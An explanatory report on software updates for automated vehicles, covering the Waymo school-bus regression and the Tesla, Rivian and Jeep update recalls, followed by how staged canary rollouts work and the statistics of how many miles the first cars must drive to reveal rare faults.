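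The best-documented incident happened on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order a recall, published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus was picking up students on a two-way street in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

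The car then sent a query to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. Four did so while the Waymo car was waiting, and the fifth had been behind it.

This failure differed from the one that prompted Waymo's recall. The software had not classified the car as an obstruction. The car stopped and stayed where it was until a person gave it a wrong answer, and re-ranking the driving rules could not have prevented that.

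The software still contributed to the error. In daylight, it could not tell on its own that a bus with flashing lights and two extended arms had its signals on, and it treated one person's answer as enough reason to go. A remote agent's mistake is like one human driver's error, since another agent might have answered correctly, but every car running that release may have had the same difficulty recognising the signals. Waymo seems to have been working on this kind of problem. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a spokesperson mentioned collecting data with the district on different light patterns and conditions.

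Other evidence also suggests more than one cause. Hafezizadeh said that some of the cars had not stopped at all before reaching the bus, whereas the recall covers cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off. Waymo attributed 12 citations across all its cities to the regression, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six. Some of the difference may come from violations that did not lead to citations.

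The dates are also consistent with an older fault. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* counts the violations starting in the first week of classes in August 2025, about a month before the release reached most of the fleet. A violation that early would have come from either one of the few cars that already had the release or a fault that predated it.

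Koopman thinks the behaviour around school buses would be uncomfortable for Waymo to explain, whether it was old or new. If it was old, the company had either missed it or left it alone until the public complained. If it was new, Waymo had gathered its impressive mileage with different software, so that mileage was no guide to how the new release would behave around school buses.

Koopman's second point is correct about the regression itself. Most of the software presumably stayed the same in August, so most of the earlier record probably still applied, but it was not evidence about behaviour that depended on the new predictions. His first point seems at least as relevant to the violations that continued through the winter.

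NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025, asked Waymo for the exact software version in each incident, the time of any request for remote assistance, and Waymo's view of the cause. That information would settle the matter, but no public document appears to sort the incidents by version, remote-assistance timing or cause.

### Did the hotfix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query, which is a review of whether a completed recall has solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the agency marked the total as confidential and that opening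 a query is not a finding that the fix failed. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining why the incidents continued and whether the recall was adequate.

The weekly rate of incidents may have fallen after the hotfix, even though most of them came after it. Austin had about 13 weeks of school before 17 November and roughly 24 afterwards. If NHTSA counted incidents to the end of the school year, an even split before and after the hotfix would mean the weekly rate had fallen by nearly half. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile could have fallen further.

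The Austin school district recorded too few violations to show whether the rate fell that winter. It counted 19 in the 13 weeks to 20 November and five more in the roughly five school weeks from then to mid-January. The average fell from about 1.5 a week to 1, but if the underlying rate had not changed, there would still have been about a 1 in 4 chance of five or fewer violations in the second period.

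Later evidence is more favourable to Waymo. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports a violation on 25 March 2026, which the NTSB added to its investigation. Waymo told reporters in November that it had "received no citations since March", a period with about 20 weeks of school. At an average of even one citation a week, going that long without any would be practically impossible by chance. If the statement is accurate and Austin was still citing every violation its cameras caught, Waymo must have fixed most of the remaining problem, probably with changes it made after the recall.

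So the hotfix may well have removed the defect described in the recall report while the cars kept making the same error for other reasons. Something similar happened with the freeway closures in 2026, when new errors appeared in the autumn after the June software. A completed recall is therefore good evidence of which software the cars have, but weaker evidence of how they will behave.

Whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses is still in dispute. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that he was confident the cars were better, and noted that no incident involved a collision. Koopman made a rough calculation and thought they were perhaps ten times worse.

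The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 3,500 between August and mid-January. Waymo's cars made 24 of those, or 0.7%. They did better than human drivers if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin, and Koopman's estimate is right if they made up about 0.07%. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, but no figure appears to be public.

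The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

### Three updates that went wrong within hours

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent firmware 2021.36.5.2, known to drivers as FSD Beta 10.3, to owners trying out its Full Self-Driving software. Despite its name, the software was a driver-assistance system that the driver had to supervise at all times. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) puts the number of affected cars at 11,704.

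Each car had two chips that needed to communicate. One of them, which ran the neural networks that interpret video, went into a low-power state while the parked car was in certain standby modes. After the update, the connection between the chips could fail when the car woke up, and the networks then ran irregularly. They sometimes assigned other vehicles a negative speed, presumably because they judge motion from successive images and some of those were late or missing. The rest of the software could then wrongly predict an imminent collision with a car ahead, so it sounded a warning or applied the automatic emergency brake.

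Owners began reporting false alarms and sudden braking on Sunday morning. Within hours Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, it switched off the collision warning and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. Engineers had reproduced the fault and found its cause by that evening. They tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday all but 17 of the cars had the correction. Tesla knew of no crashes.

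Rivian, an American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, introduced a fault in the last step of distributing update 2023.42. Its head of software, Wassym Bensaid, told Electrek that the company had tested the correct version for over a month on at least 1,000 vehicles. On 13 November 2023 somebody selected the wrong link, and customers received a different build with the wrong digital certificate. Vehicles use these certificates to check that software is genuine. Staff had tested the faulty build on at least two vehicles, but these were developers' vehicles, which the wrong certificate did not affect.

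A Rivian software update hung during installation on customers' vehicles and disabled most of the infotainment system. The defroster controls could also be unavailable, which can leave a driver unable to see through the windscreen. According to Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024), the company recognised the problem and cancelled the update within two hours, by which time 1,463 vehicles had installed it.

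Bensaid put the share at around 3% of customers' vehicles, which implies a fleet of roughly 49,000. The update spread slowly because each owner had to start the installation. Rivian's engineers at first feared that technicians would have to visit every affected vehicle, but enough of the electronics still worked that they could send a repair wirelessly. They released it on 15 November, and all 1,463 vehicles had it by the 19th. Bensaid said Rivian would try future updates on ordinary customers' vehicles before sending them to everyone else.

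The Jeep fault was the most dangerous of the three. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep released an update for the wireless communication module in its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) from FCA US, Jeep's parent company, incomplete communication between this module and the processor controlling the hybrid drive could make the processor reset. If it reset while the vehicle was moving, the vehicle could lose power without warning. The update was in 24,238 vehicles.

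*Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025) reports that owners were the first to notice the problems. Over the weekend, they wrote on internet forums about error messages, sudden loss of power and being stranded. Some dealers did not yet know that the update was the cause. Jeep cancelled the update and sent out an automatic rollback to the previous software on Saturday evening. Owners had to park somewhere with good mobile reception and leave the vehicle switched on for at least ten minutes to receive it.

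FCA US's safety office did not open its investigation until Tuesday 14 October. NHTSA called the same day to report more than 200 complaints. The company had 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports, all received since Friday 10 October, but knew of no crashes or injuries. A week after the update, FCA US had an interim measure in place and was still developing a final remedy.

### What these cases can show about driverless vehicles

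Only the Waymo case involved driverless vehicles, but the causes of the others had nothing to do with who was driving. A robotaxi operator could also test the right build for a month and then send out the wrong one, or update its cars' communications module and disrupt a part that nobody had meant to change. Jeep's fault resembles Waymo's because in both cases engineers changed one component and another that depended on it behaved dangerously.

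The faults that Tesla, Rivian and Jeep owners complained about within a day were different in kind from the Waymo fault that took weeks to come to light, so the gap doesn't show that faults surface faster with a driver on board. Sudden braking, a dead screen and a loss of power are obvious to anyone in the car, and a robotaxi operator would probably see them in its data just as quickly. These faults were also frequent enough to bring hundreds of reports in a few days at Jeep. Waymo's cars were driving smoothly when they passed the school buses, and only the flashing lights and the stop arm made it an error. A driver at the wheel would probably have noticed those signals and stayed put, which would have prevented the error rather than led to a report.

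The absence of crashes in the three cases with drivers doesn't show that driverless vehicles would avoid them too. A driver can steer toward the shoulder if a Jeep loses power, or pull over and wipe a misted windscreen. In a robotaxi, the software has to stop the vehicle safely, and a fault in the software or its computers could impair that ability as well. Robotaxis are designed to cope with such failures, but the records of these three updates don't show whether they would.

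Because people were still driving its cars, Tesla could also switch off emergency braking for a day, though this made the cars somewhat less safe. Waymo lacks this option because it has nobody to take over a function of its driving software. It can restrict where and when its cars drive, take them off the road, or leave them running with the fault while engineers prepare a correction. In October 2025 Waymo left them running, and Austin and the company disagreed over whether that was acceptable.

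Requiring owners to install updates can limit the spread of a faulty one, but it also slows the fix. It kept Rivian's faulty build to about 3% of the fleet, a protection that does not exist when the operator owns the cars and installs every update itself. Fixes took longer because Tesla could not reach its last 17 cars within the week and Jeep owners had to find good reception, whereas Waymo could confirm that all its affected cars had the hotfix.

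| | Waymo, 2025 | Tesla, 2021 | Rivian, 2023 | Jeep, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was driving | Nobody; driverless | Driver supervising an assistance system | Driver | Driver |
| What changed | Prediction of other road users | Firmware that broke a link between two chips | Wrong build, with wrong certificate | Communications module |
| Effect | Cars drove on past stopped school buses | False warnings and emergency braking | Infotainment and defroster controls failed | Possible loss of drive power |
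| Vehicles with the fault | 3,067 | 11,704 | 1,463 | 24,238 |
| First sign of trouble | About a week after broad deployment | Next morning | Within two hours | Within about a day |
| Who noticed | Waymo's monitoring; news media | Owners | Owners and Rivian | Owners |
| First countermeasure | Hotfix from 5 November, about seven weeks after broad deployment | Cancellation, features off, rollback, all within a day | Cancellation within two hours | Cancellation; rollback from the next evening |
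| Correction complete | 17 November, about nine weeks after broad deployment | 99.8% of cars within six days | Six days | Final remedy still in development after a week |
| Known crashes from the fault | None | None | None | None |
| Main source | NHTSA | Tesla | Rivian | FCA US |

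## How does a staged rollout work?

In a staged rollout, the operator sends a release to a few vehicles, checks how they drive, and then extends it to growing shares of the fleet. Engineers call the first group the canary group, after the birds that miners took underground to warn of poisonous gas. Rivian's faulty update spread less widely because owners were slow to install it, but an operator that owns its whole fleet has to create such a delay on purpose.

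### Where canary releases come from

Staged rollouts come from web services, where engineers may change the software several times a day. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's books on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), attributes most of the company's incidents to new programs or new settings. It argues that tests beforehand can't find every fault because no test environment exactly matches the real service.

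In a canary release, engineers run the new version on a small part of the real service for a limited time and compare it with the rest, called the control. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. According to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Some of the other incidents presumably have nothing to do with new software.

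*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes a more elaborate staged rollout at Microsoft, where a release passes through groups of users called rings.

| Ring | Users | Time in the ring | Main condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | No serious bug that worsens key measurements by more than about 10% |
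| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | As above, and no fall in use of the product |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | The new feature helps, and nothing important gets worse |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | Measurable improvement |

Within each ring, some randomly chosen users keep the old version for comparison. Without this group, engineers can only compare this week's program crashes with last week's, and usage varies so much from week to week that they can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more.

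### Before a release drives without a human

A car release goes through much more testing than a web page does before it reaches its canary group. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe Waymo's testing in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. Their account is six years old, but Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), also writing for Waymo, say in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that the criteria have stayed reasonably stable since.

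Most of the testing takes place in simulation. Engineers rerun recordings of earlier drives with the new release in control. The other road users in those recordings were reacting to the old software, so the simulator has to model how they would respond to the new release. Waymo measures how often the release would have crashed and how badly, whether it finished its trips, and whether it obeyed the rules of the road. It also tests the release in thousands of emergencies caused by other road users and compares the results with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. Each group of these scenarios has its own minimum passing score. Individual developers can run the replays themselves, so they presumably catch many faults before they reach any committee.

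On a closed course, engineers recreate selected situations with a real vehicle. They check whether the car handles them safely and whether the simulator predicted its behaviour accurately. If a car takes 40 metres to stop and the simulator assumed 35, some of the simulated near misses would have been collisions. Waymo uses physical tests selectively, so a release may not go through all of them.

A developer can also run a new release on a car without letting it drive, which the industry often calls shadow mode. The old release drives while the new one receives the same sensor data, and engineers look for moments when the two would have acted differently. The comparison is safe, but it stops being useful soon after the releases disagree. If only the new release would have braked, the traffic a few seconds later is reacting to a car that didn't brake, so engineers can no longer see what the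 new release would have faced. The car also needs enough computing power to run both releases at once. Webb and colleagues don't include shadow mode in their two main ways of predicting how a release would perform, which are replay and supervised driving.

In supervised driving, the new release controls a real car on public roads with a trained safety driver at the wheel. The driver takes over when a situation looks dangerous, so engineers don't know whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Waymo therefore simulates what would have happened without each takeover and counts the resulting collisions. Webb and colleagues consider this evidence more credible than replay because the release was driving nearly all the time, but it accumulates only as fast as the cars can drive in ordinary traffic.

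Waymo doesn't publish a pass mark for moving from one of these steps to the next, and the industry has no common one. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. Some check the results against requirements set before the tests. Others also rely on experience when it is unclear whether they have tested enough, and limited time and equipment can restrict how much testing they do. The steps don't always come in a fixed order, since engineers return to simulation when the software changes.

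### Who approves a release, and how it spreads

At Waymo, a software release needs approval at three levels before it can run in vehicles with nobody at the wheel. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, including predicted collisions, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and stops that hold up traffic. The specialist in charge of each evaluation method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior managers and engineers turns the reports into a recommendation, and the Safety Board, a group of executives, makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to lower a target for a release that has narrowly missed it.

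Failing one criterion rarely decides the outcome, because the committee and the board weigh all twelve together. But Favarò and colleagues write that single events have blocked entire deployments and led Waymo to restrict releases already on the road.

The Safety Board also decides how the release spreads. It can cap the miles the fleet may drive, divide those miles among cities, and exclude conditions in which engineers have less confidence, such as dense fog. A city with heavier rain might get fewer miles at first.

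The first driverless vehicles then receive the release, and Waymo watches them more closely than usual to see whether they drive as the tests predicted. If they do, Waymo sends it to more vehicles in each city, following a plan made for that release. If they don't, engineers on call day and night can stop all or part of the fleet from operating. The Field Safety Committee, which has members from several departments, reviews the problem and decides what else to do.

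### How engineers watch, stop and reverse a release

The waiting period between steps has to be long enough for the vehicles to encounter a fair sample of the conditions the whole fleet will face. For a web service, that may mean including the busiest hour of the day, while cars also need to drive in rain, in darkness and during school runs. One engineer whom Song and colleagues interviewed described release phases that end at a mileage target, which a small group takes longer to reach. At 100 miles a day each, 45 cars would need about 22 days to drive 100,000 miles, while 450 cars would need just over two.

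During the wait, engineers compare the vehicles on the new release with those still on the old one. Both groups should be driving at the same time and in the same places, or a wet week could look like a bad release. Xia and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how large each group must be:

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{(\Delta\mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the measurement's average, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\Delta$ the smallest relative change that engineers want to detect. A group of $n$ users gives them roughly an 80% chance of detecting such a change at the usual 5% significance level. Because $\Delta$ is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users.

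In one group of users who got Microsoft Office updates early, a week of data was enough to detect a 10% change in program crashes. A second week lowered the smallest detectable change only to 8%, because most of the users were the same in both weeks. A fleet of cars has a small advantage, since another week brings new traffic even to the same cars. But injury crashes are far too rare to compare in a small group, so engineers have to track more frequent signs of trouble, such as near collisions.

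A stop rule specifies in advance which result will halt the rollout. At Microsoft, staff receive an alert when a measurement passes a threshold, and they can set the system to shut down the rollout automatically if the harm is extreme. If a canary's error rate is too far above the control's, Google recommends either pausing the canary and restoring the old version or having a person investigate. Thresholds that are too strict cause so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them, while thresholds that are too loose let a bad release reach the next group. Driving poses a further difficulty because some failures happen once and never again under the same conditions. A tester at a Chinese carmaker described critical failures like this to Song and colleagues, and none of the interviewees had a general solution for them.

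Rollback is fastest when the old release is still on the vehicle. Many phones and some cars have two storage areas so that they can keep it. The update goes into the idle area while the computer runs from the other, and a restart switches between them. If the new copy fails to start properly, the computer can return to the old one without downloading anything. Google's engineers describe an equivalent for web services that keeps a second complete copy of the service on standby, which takes twice as many machines. Waymo doesn't disclose whether its cars store two releases. The cars do have a second computer that can bring them to a safe stop if the main one fails, but it doesn't restore older software.

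None of this helps if the released build is not the one that passed the tests. A common safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. If any part of the file changes, so does the code. Comparing the fingerprints of the tested and released builds would probably have caught Rivian's mistake. Google also wants builds to be reproducible, so that the same source code always produces the same program.

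Matching files are not quite enough for learned models, though. An engineer in the interview study pointed out that a model may behave differently after developers compress and convert it for the smaller computer in a vehicle. Tests of the original model are then less reliable evidence of how the car will behave, so engineers have to repeat at least some of them with the converted version.

Settings and data can do as much damage as new code. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes putting both through the same stages as code. The security firm CrowdStrike had no such stages for the detection data that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Waymo also applied its April 2026 flood restrictions to the whole fleet within a day. That was probably the right choice, because a mistaken restriction usually makes cars avoid a road they could have used.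 But a map change can also send cars onto other streets, so there is still some risk.

### What does not carry over from web services

Rolling back a bad release takes longer on a car than on a web service, which can send a user's next request to the old version within seconds. To switch software, a car has to finish its trip or pull over, and then restart while parked. The quickest response is therefore to stop giving trips to the cars that have the bad release. Waymo knows which software each car runs and can restrict part of its fleet, so it can presumably do this.

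Errors in driving software can also injure people, whereas a user whose web page fails to load usually just tries again. Google's engineers work with an "error budget", the amount of failure that a service can have while still meeting its targets, and a canary uses up some of it. No operator could budget for injuries in this way, even though all driving carries some risk. This is one reason to do so much testing before the canary group. In a web service the canary may be the first serious test of a release, whereas Waymo treats early driverless driving as a check on predictions it has already made.

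Consent is a harder problem. Microsoft's early rings consist largely of people who volunteered to try unfinished software. Robotaxi passengers have chosen to ride in a driverless car, though they probably don't know which release it runs, and nearby cyclists haven't agreed to take part at all. A staged rollout exposes fewer bystanders to the new release, but those who are exposed still have no choice.

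Operators could fairly defend allowing updates by arguing that bystanders never agreed to the old release either, or to sharing the road with newly licensed teenagers, and that a new release is normally meant to be safer than the last. The argument is weaker as a defense of how they introduce updates, because an operator could protect bystanders further by putting safety drivers in the first cars, although this would make the rollout slower and more expensive.

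### What operators disclose

Waymo has published more about its releases than most operators. It outlines the twelve criteria, the three levels of approval, and a gradual rollout under a plan, but it doesn't disclose how many vehicles are in the first group, how many steps follow, how long each lasts, or how many miles it allows. It also doesn't say which measurements would stop a rollout, at what values, or whether anything stops one automatically. Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, saying that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. In a summary of the paper, Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

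In the school-bus recall report from NHTSA, Waymo wrote that it installed the hotfix "as part of an incremental release transition process", which took 12 days. The freeway software of June 2026 took 13 days. The ordinary release of November 2024 took seven weeks, even though the fleet was much smaller. Waymo can evidently shorten its steps when it is correcting a safety defect, but the recall reports don't show which ones.

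In June 2026, Waymo also staged its return to freeways. According to NHTSA's construction-zone report, freeway trips resumed nine days after the first cars received the new software and four days before the last car had it. During those nine days, Waymo could learn from driverless trips whether the release had broken anything on ordinary streets. Because those trips didn't use freeways, the evidence of how the software handled a closed freeway lane must have come from simulation, closed courses or supervised driving.

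Other companies publish less about their releases, or something different. The automated-trucking companies Aurora and Gatik have published frameworks for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW developed and released a system that drives private cars in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but cautions that its example numbers sacrifice some realism. Zoox, Tesla and Baidu do not appear to have published a comparable account of how they approve a driverless release and spread it through a fleet.

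It is hard to judge any particular rollout from outside the company. The August 2025 release that caused the school-bus regression took about four weeks to reach most of Waymo's fleet, so it probably went through several steps. But nobody outside Waymo can say whether the early cars showed a warning sign or whether a stricter rule for halting the rollout would have caught the fault.

### How much exposure does staging save?

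The expected number of errors before engineers remove a faulty release is

$$E = V \times m \times e \times d$$

where $V$ is the number of vehicles running the release, $m$ the miles each drives in a day, $e$ the number of errors per mile, and $d$ the number of days until removal. In a staged rollout, one calculates this for each step and adds the results.

Suppose a new release makes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles. The fleet has 4,488 vehicles, the number Rivers reported for Waymo in November, and each drives 100 miles a day, slightly more than Waymo's cars seem to have averaged in 2025. If every vehicle gets the release at once, engineers withdraw it after a week. In a staged rollout, 1% of the fleet runs it for a week without anyone noticing the fault, then 10% runs it for another week before engineers withdraw it. These percentages are invented because no operator's real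 ones are public.

| | Vehicles | Days | Miles | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4,488 | 7 | 3.14 million | 31.4 |
| Staged, 1% of the fleet | 45 | 7 | 31,500 | 0.3 |
| Staged, 10% of the fleet | 449 | 7 | 314,300 | 3.1 |

Staging reduces the expected number of errors by almost 90%, from about 31 to 3.5. The first group would most likely have no errors, and a rarer fault could go undetected in both steps.

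The comparison overstates the benefit of staging because it assumes that engineers take a week to react in either case. Google's engineers make a similar assumption in their example. But engineers should notice a fault sooner if it occurs four or five times a day across a whole fleet than if it occurs every other day in a tenth of it. If they instead react to the third error and need one more day to withdraw the release, the all-at-once rollout leads to about 7.5 errors and the staged one to about 3.4, so staging prevents only about half of the errors.

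The length of the investigation after the first errors appear determines which assumption is closer to the truth. In the school-bus case, Waymo decided to send out a hotfix more than five weeks after the first known event. With a delay that long, the number of vehicles running the release matters a great deal if the operator pauses the rollout while engineers investigate. Waymo's release had already reached most of the fleet when that first event occurred, so a pause would have come too late.

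The same formula gives the added exposure from staging a correction. If the school-bus hotfix spread evenly over its 12 days, at about two million fleet miles a week, cars without it drove about 1.7 million miles, enough for roughly one more citation. Installing it on every car on the first day would have avoided most of that exposure, but any new fault in the hotfix would then have reached the whole fleet at once.

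## What can the first vehicles to get an update reveal, and what do they miss?

A canary group reveals a fault only if the fault produces an error while the group is running the release and somebody recognises it as an error. The chance of this depends mostly on how far the group drives, so engineers can work out beforehand which faults a group of a given size will probably catch. It is unlikely to catch errors that are dangerous but rare.

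### Three million miles for a one-in-a-million fault

Suppose a new release makes a certain error at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that the errors are independent. The chance of driving one mile without the error is $1-\lambda$. The chance of driving $M$ miles without it is $(1-\lambda)^M$, which for a small rate is almost exactly $e^{-\lambda M}$. The chance of seeing at least one error is what remains:

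$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda M}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, $e^{-\lambda M}$ has to fall to 0.05, which happens when $\lambda M$ reaches about 3. The group therefore needs to drive about $3/\lambda$ miles. Conversely, engineers who have seen no error in $M$ miles can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/M$.

In a fleet of 4,000 vehicles that each drive 150 miles a day, a fault that occurs on average once per million miles would appear about every 40 hours, so it is well worth finding. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires three million miles of driving.

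| Vehicles with the new release | Miles a day | Days for a 95% chance of an error | Chance of an error within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (1%) | 6,000 | 500 | 4% |
| 400 (10%) | 60,000 | 50 | 34% |
| 4,000 (all) | 600,000 | 5 | 98.5% |

An operator that ran each stage for a week would miss the fault 24 times out of 25 at the 1% stage and about two times out of three at the 10% stage.

The first error comes after a million combined miles on average, whether 40 cars or 4,000 drive them, so updating a small group first limits only the errors that come after the first one.

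The formula also works only if monitoring catches every error. If monitoring catches only a quarter of them, the group needs to drive four times as many miles.

### Errors that the old release made too

A single error after the update proves little if the old release occasionally made the same one. Engineers then have to show that the error has become more frequent, which takes much more driving.

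Counts of rare, independent events have a convenient property here: the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about ½, almost whatever the average. Suppose the old release errs at a rate $\lambda_0$ and the new one errs $R$ times as often. If engineers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the rise, the averages of the two square roots must lie $2 \times 1.645$ standard deviations apart. That gives

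$$M \approx \frac{2.7}{\lambda_0\,(\sqrt{R}-1)^2}$$

Engineers need about 16 million miles of driving to detect that an error rate has doubled from one per million miles to two. The whole fleet drives that far in 26 days, but 10% of the fleet would take about nine months and 1% more than seven years. Detecting a 20% rise takes about 300 million miles, which is more than all Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. These figures assume that engineers know the old rate exactly, and without that knowledge they would need more miles.

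### Which faults show up early?

Faults at start-up are the easiest to catch, because finding them depends on how many vehicles restart and hardly at all on how far they drive. If an update fails on one vehicle in 20, a group of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one that fails, probably on the first day. But the group has to resemble the fleet. Rivian's staff had tried the faulty build on developers' vehicles, which accepted the wrong certificate, so the test missed the fault. Tesla's 2021 fault appeared only when a parked car woke from certain standby modes, so a test car that staff kept running all day might never have shown it.

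Defects that appear only in rare road situations are much harder to detect with the first vehicles to get an update. Waymo's utility-pole defect led to one reported collision in the entire fleet, so nobody could expect 40 cars to reveal it in a few weeks.

Extra miles may not help at all in finding faults that appear only in certain seasons or places. A group of vehicles driving in Phoenix in June can't reveal a fault that needs snow. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn against treating summer driving as a sample of winter conditions, and add that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where the later fleet will drive. Similarly, if 40 cars pass the same cones at a freeway closure, they have tested the software on only one closure, and the next may look different.

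Some faults arise only when vehicles with the new release meet each other or share a service, so they may stay hidden until the last stages of a rollout. Suppose the release makes a car wait for the other to go first when two fleet cars meet at a narrow gap. If both have the release, neither moves. When 1% of the fleet has the release, both cars have it in only 1 in 10,000 meetings between fleet cars. At 10%, both have it in 1 in 100. Similarly, a release that makes cars ask remote staff for help twice as often adds only 1% to the staff's work when 1% of the cars run it, but doubles their work when every car does.

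### Why did nobody catch the school-bus fault sooner?

Waymo has not explained why the early stages of its August 2025 release didn't reveal the fault, so any explanation is inference. Low mileage alone might be the reason. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and broad deployment came about four weeks after the date on the release. If 5% of the miles in those weeks were driven on the new software, the early cars drove about 400,000 miles. The fault later led to one citation per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, the early cars had only a 23% chance of getting at least one citation.

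But errors were more frequent than citations. If there were five errors for each citation, the chance that the early cars made at least one error rises to 74%. In that case, Waymo's data probably contained an error that nobody recognised as the sign of a new fault.

That is quite plausible, because the cars may have occasionally passed school buses before. In its recall report, published by NHTSA, Waymo mentions "increased rates" of such events, which suggests that the earlier rate was above zero, so one more case in late August might not have stood out.

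Where and when the early cars drove also matters. Austin's schools were open by then, but Waymo hasn't said whether any of the first cars were in Austin, or whether they drove while children were travelling to and from school. A group that drove mostly in the evenings would have met hardly any stopped school buses.

### Getting more evidence from each mile

An operator can send the early cars to places where a trigger is common. If cars near schools at the right hours meet ten times as many stopped buses per mile, they need only a tenth of the miles to meet the same number. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) sets out when a good record in a deliberately hard environment supports a claim about ordinary driving. Let $q_i$ be the chance of failure in situations of type $i$, and $t_i$ the share of situations of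 that type. The overall chance of failure is $\sum t_i q_i$. If the early cars meet more of the types with a high $q_i$, and the $q_i$ stay the same, the overall chance of failure can't be higher in ordinary driving than it was for the early cars.

Both conditions can fail, because engineers may be wrong about which situations are hard, and a stopped bus in one suburb may differ from one in another. Running the least proven software near schools without a safety driver is also uncomfortable.

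Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, divide driving into classes of situation and keep a running estimate of the risk in each. If the software has passed $t_i$ tests in a class without failing, they put its chance of failure there at $1/(2+t_i)$. With $p_i$ as the share of driving in each class, and leaving aside differences in severity, the overall estimate is

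$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{2+t_i}$$

Suppose a class makes up 1% of driving in one city and the software has passed 98 tests in it. That class contributes 0.01/100, or 1 in 10,000, to the total. In a new city where the same situations make up 10% of driving, it contributes ten times as much, and engineers need 998 passed tests to bring that back to 1 in 10,000. The total is lowest when $2+t_i$ is proportional to the square root of $p_i$, so a situation that is 100 times rarer should still get about a tenth as many tests. Haensel and colleagues measure the shares from all the vehicles in use, because one car would take far too long. The weak point is the list of classes, since a fault that depends on a distinction nobody thought to draw gets no tests of its own.

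Tracking near misses and hard braking can reveal a change in fewer miles than tracking crashes, because they happen much more often. If cars brake hard once per 1,000 miles on the old release and twice as often on the new one, 16,000 miles are enough to detect the increase, and 40 cars drive that far in under three days. The increase is a warning about crashes only if the two rise together, and Bishop and colleagues describe the link between such early indicators and actual safety as a major concern. In the school-bus case, the cars moved off smoothly, so a count of hard braking would not have revealed the problem. A car that overlooks an obstacle may even brake less than it should, which would make its record look better.

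Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software, have misled people in a similar way. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a falling disengagement rate doesn't imply a safer vehicle. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and get worse at taking over when they need to. A company judged by its disengagements also has a reason to reduce them instead of the danger.

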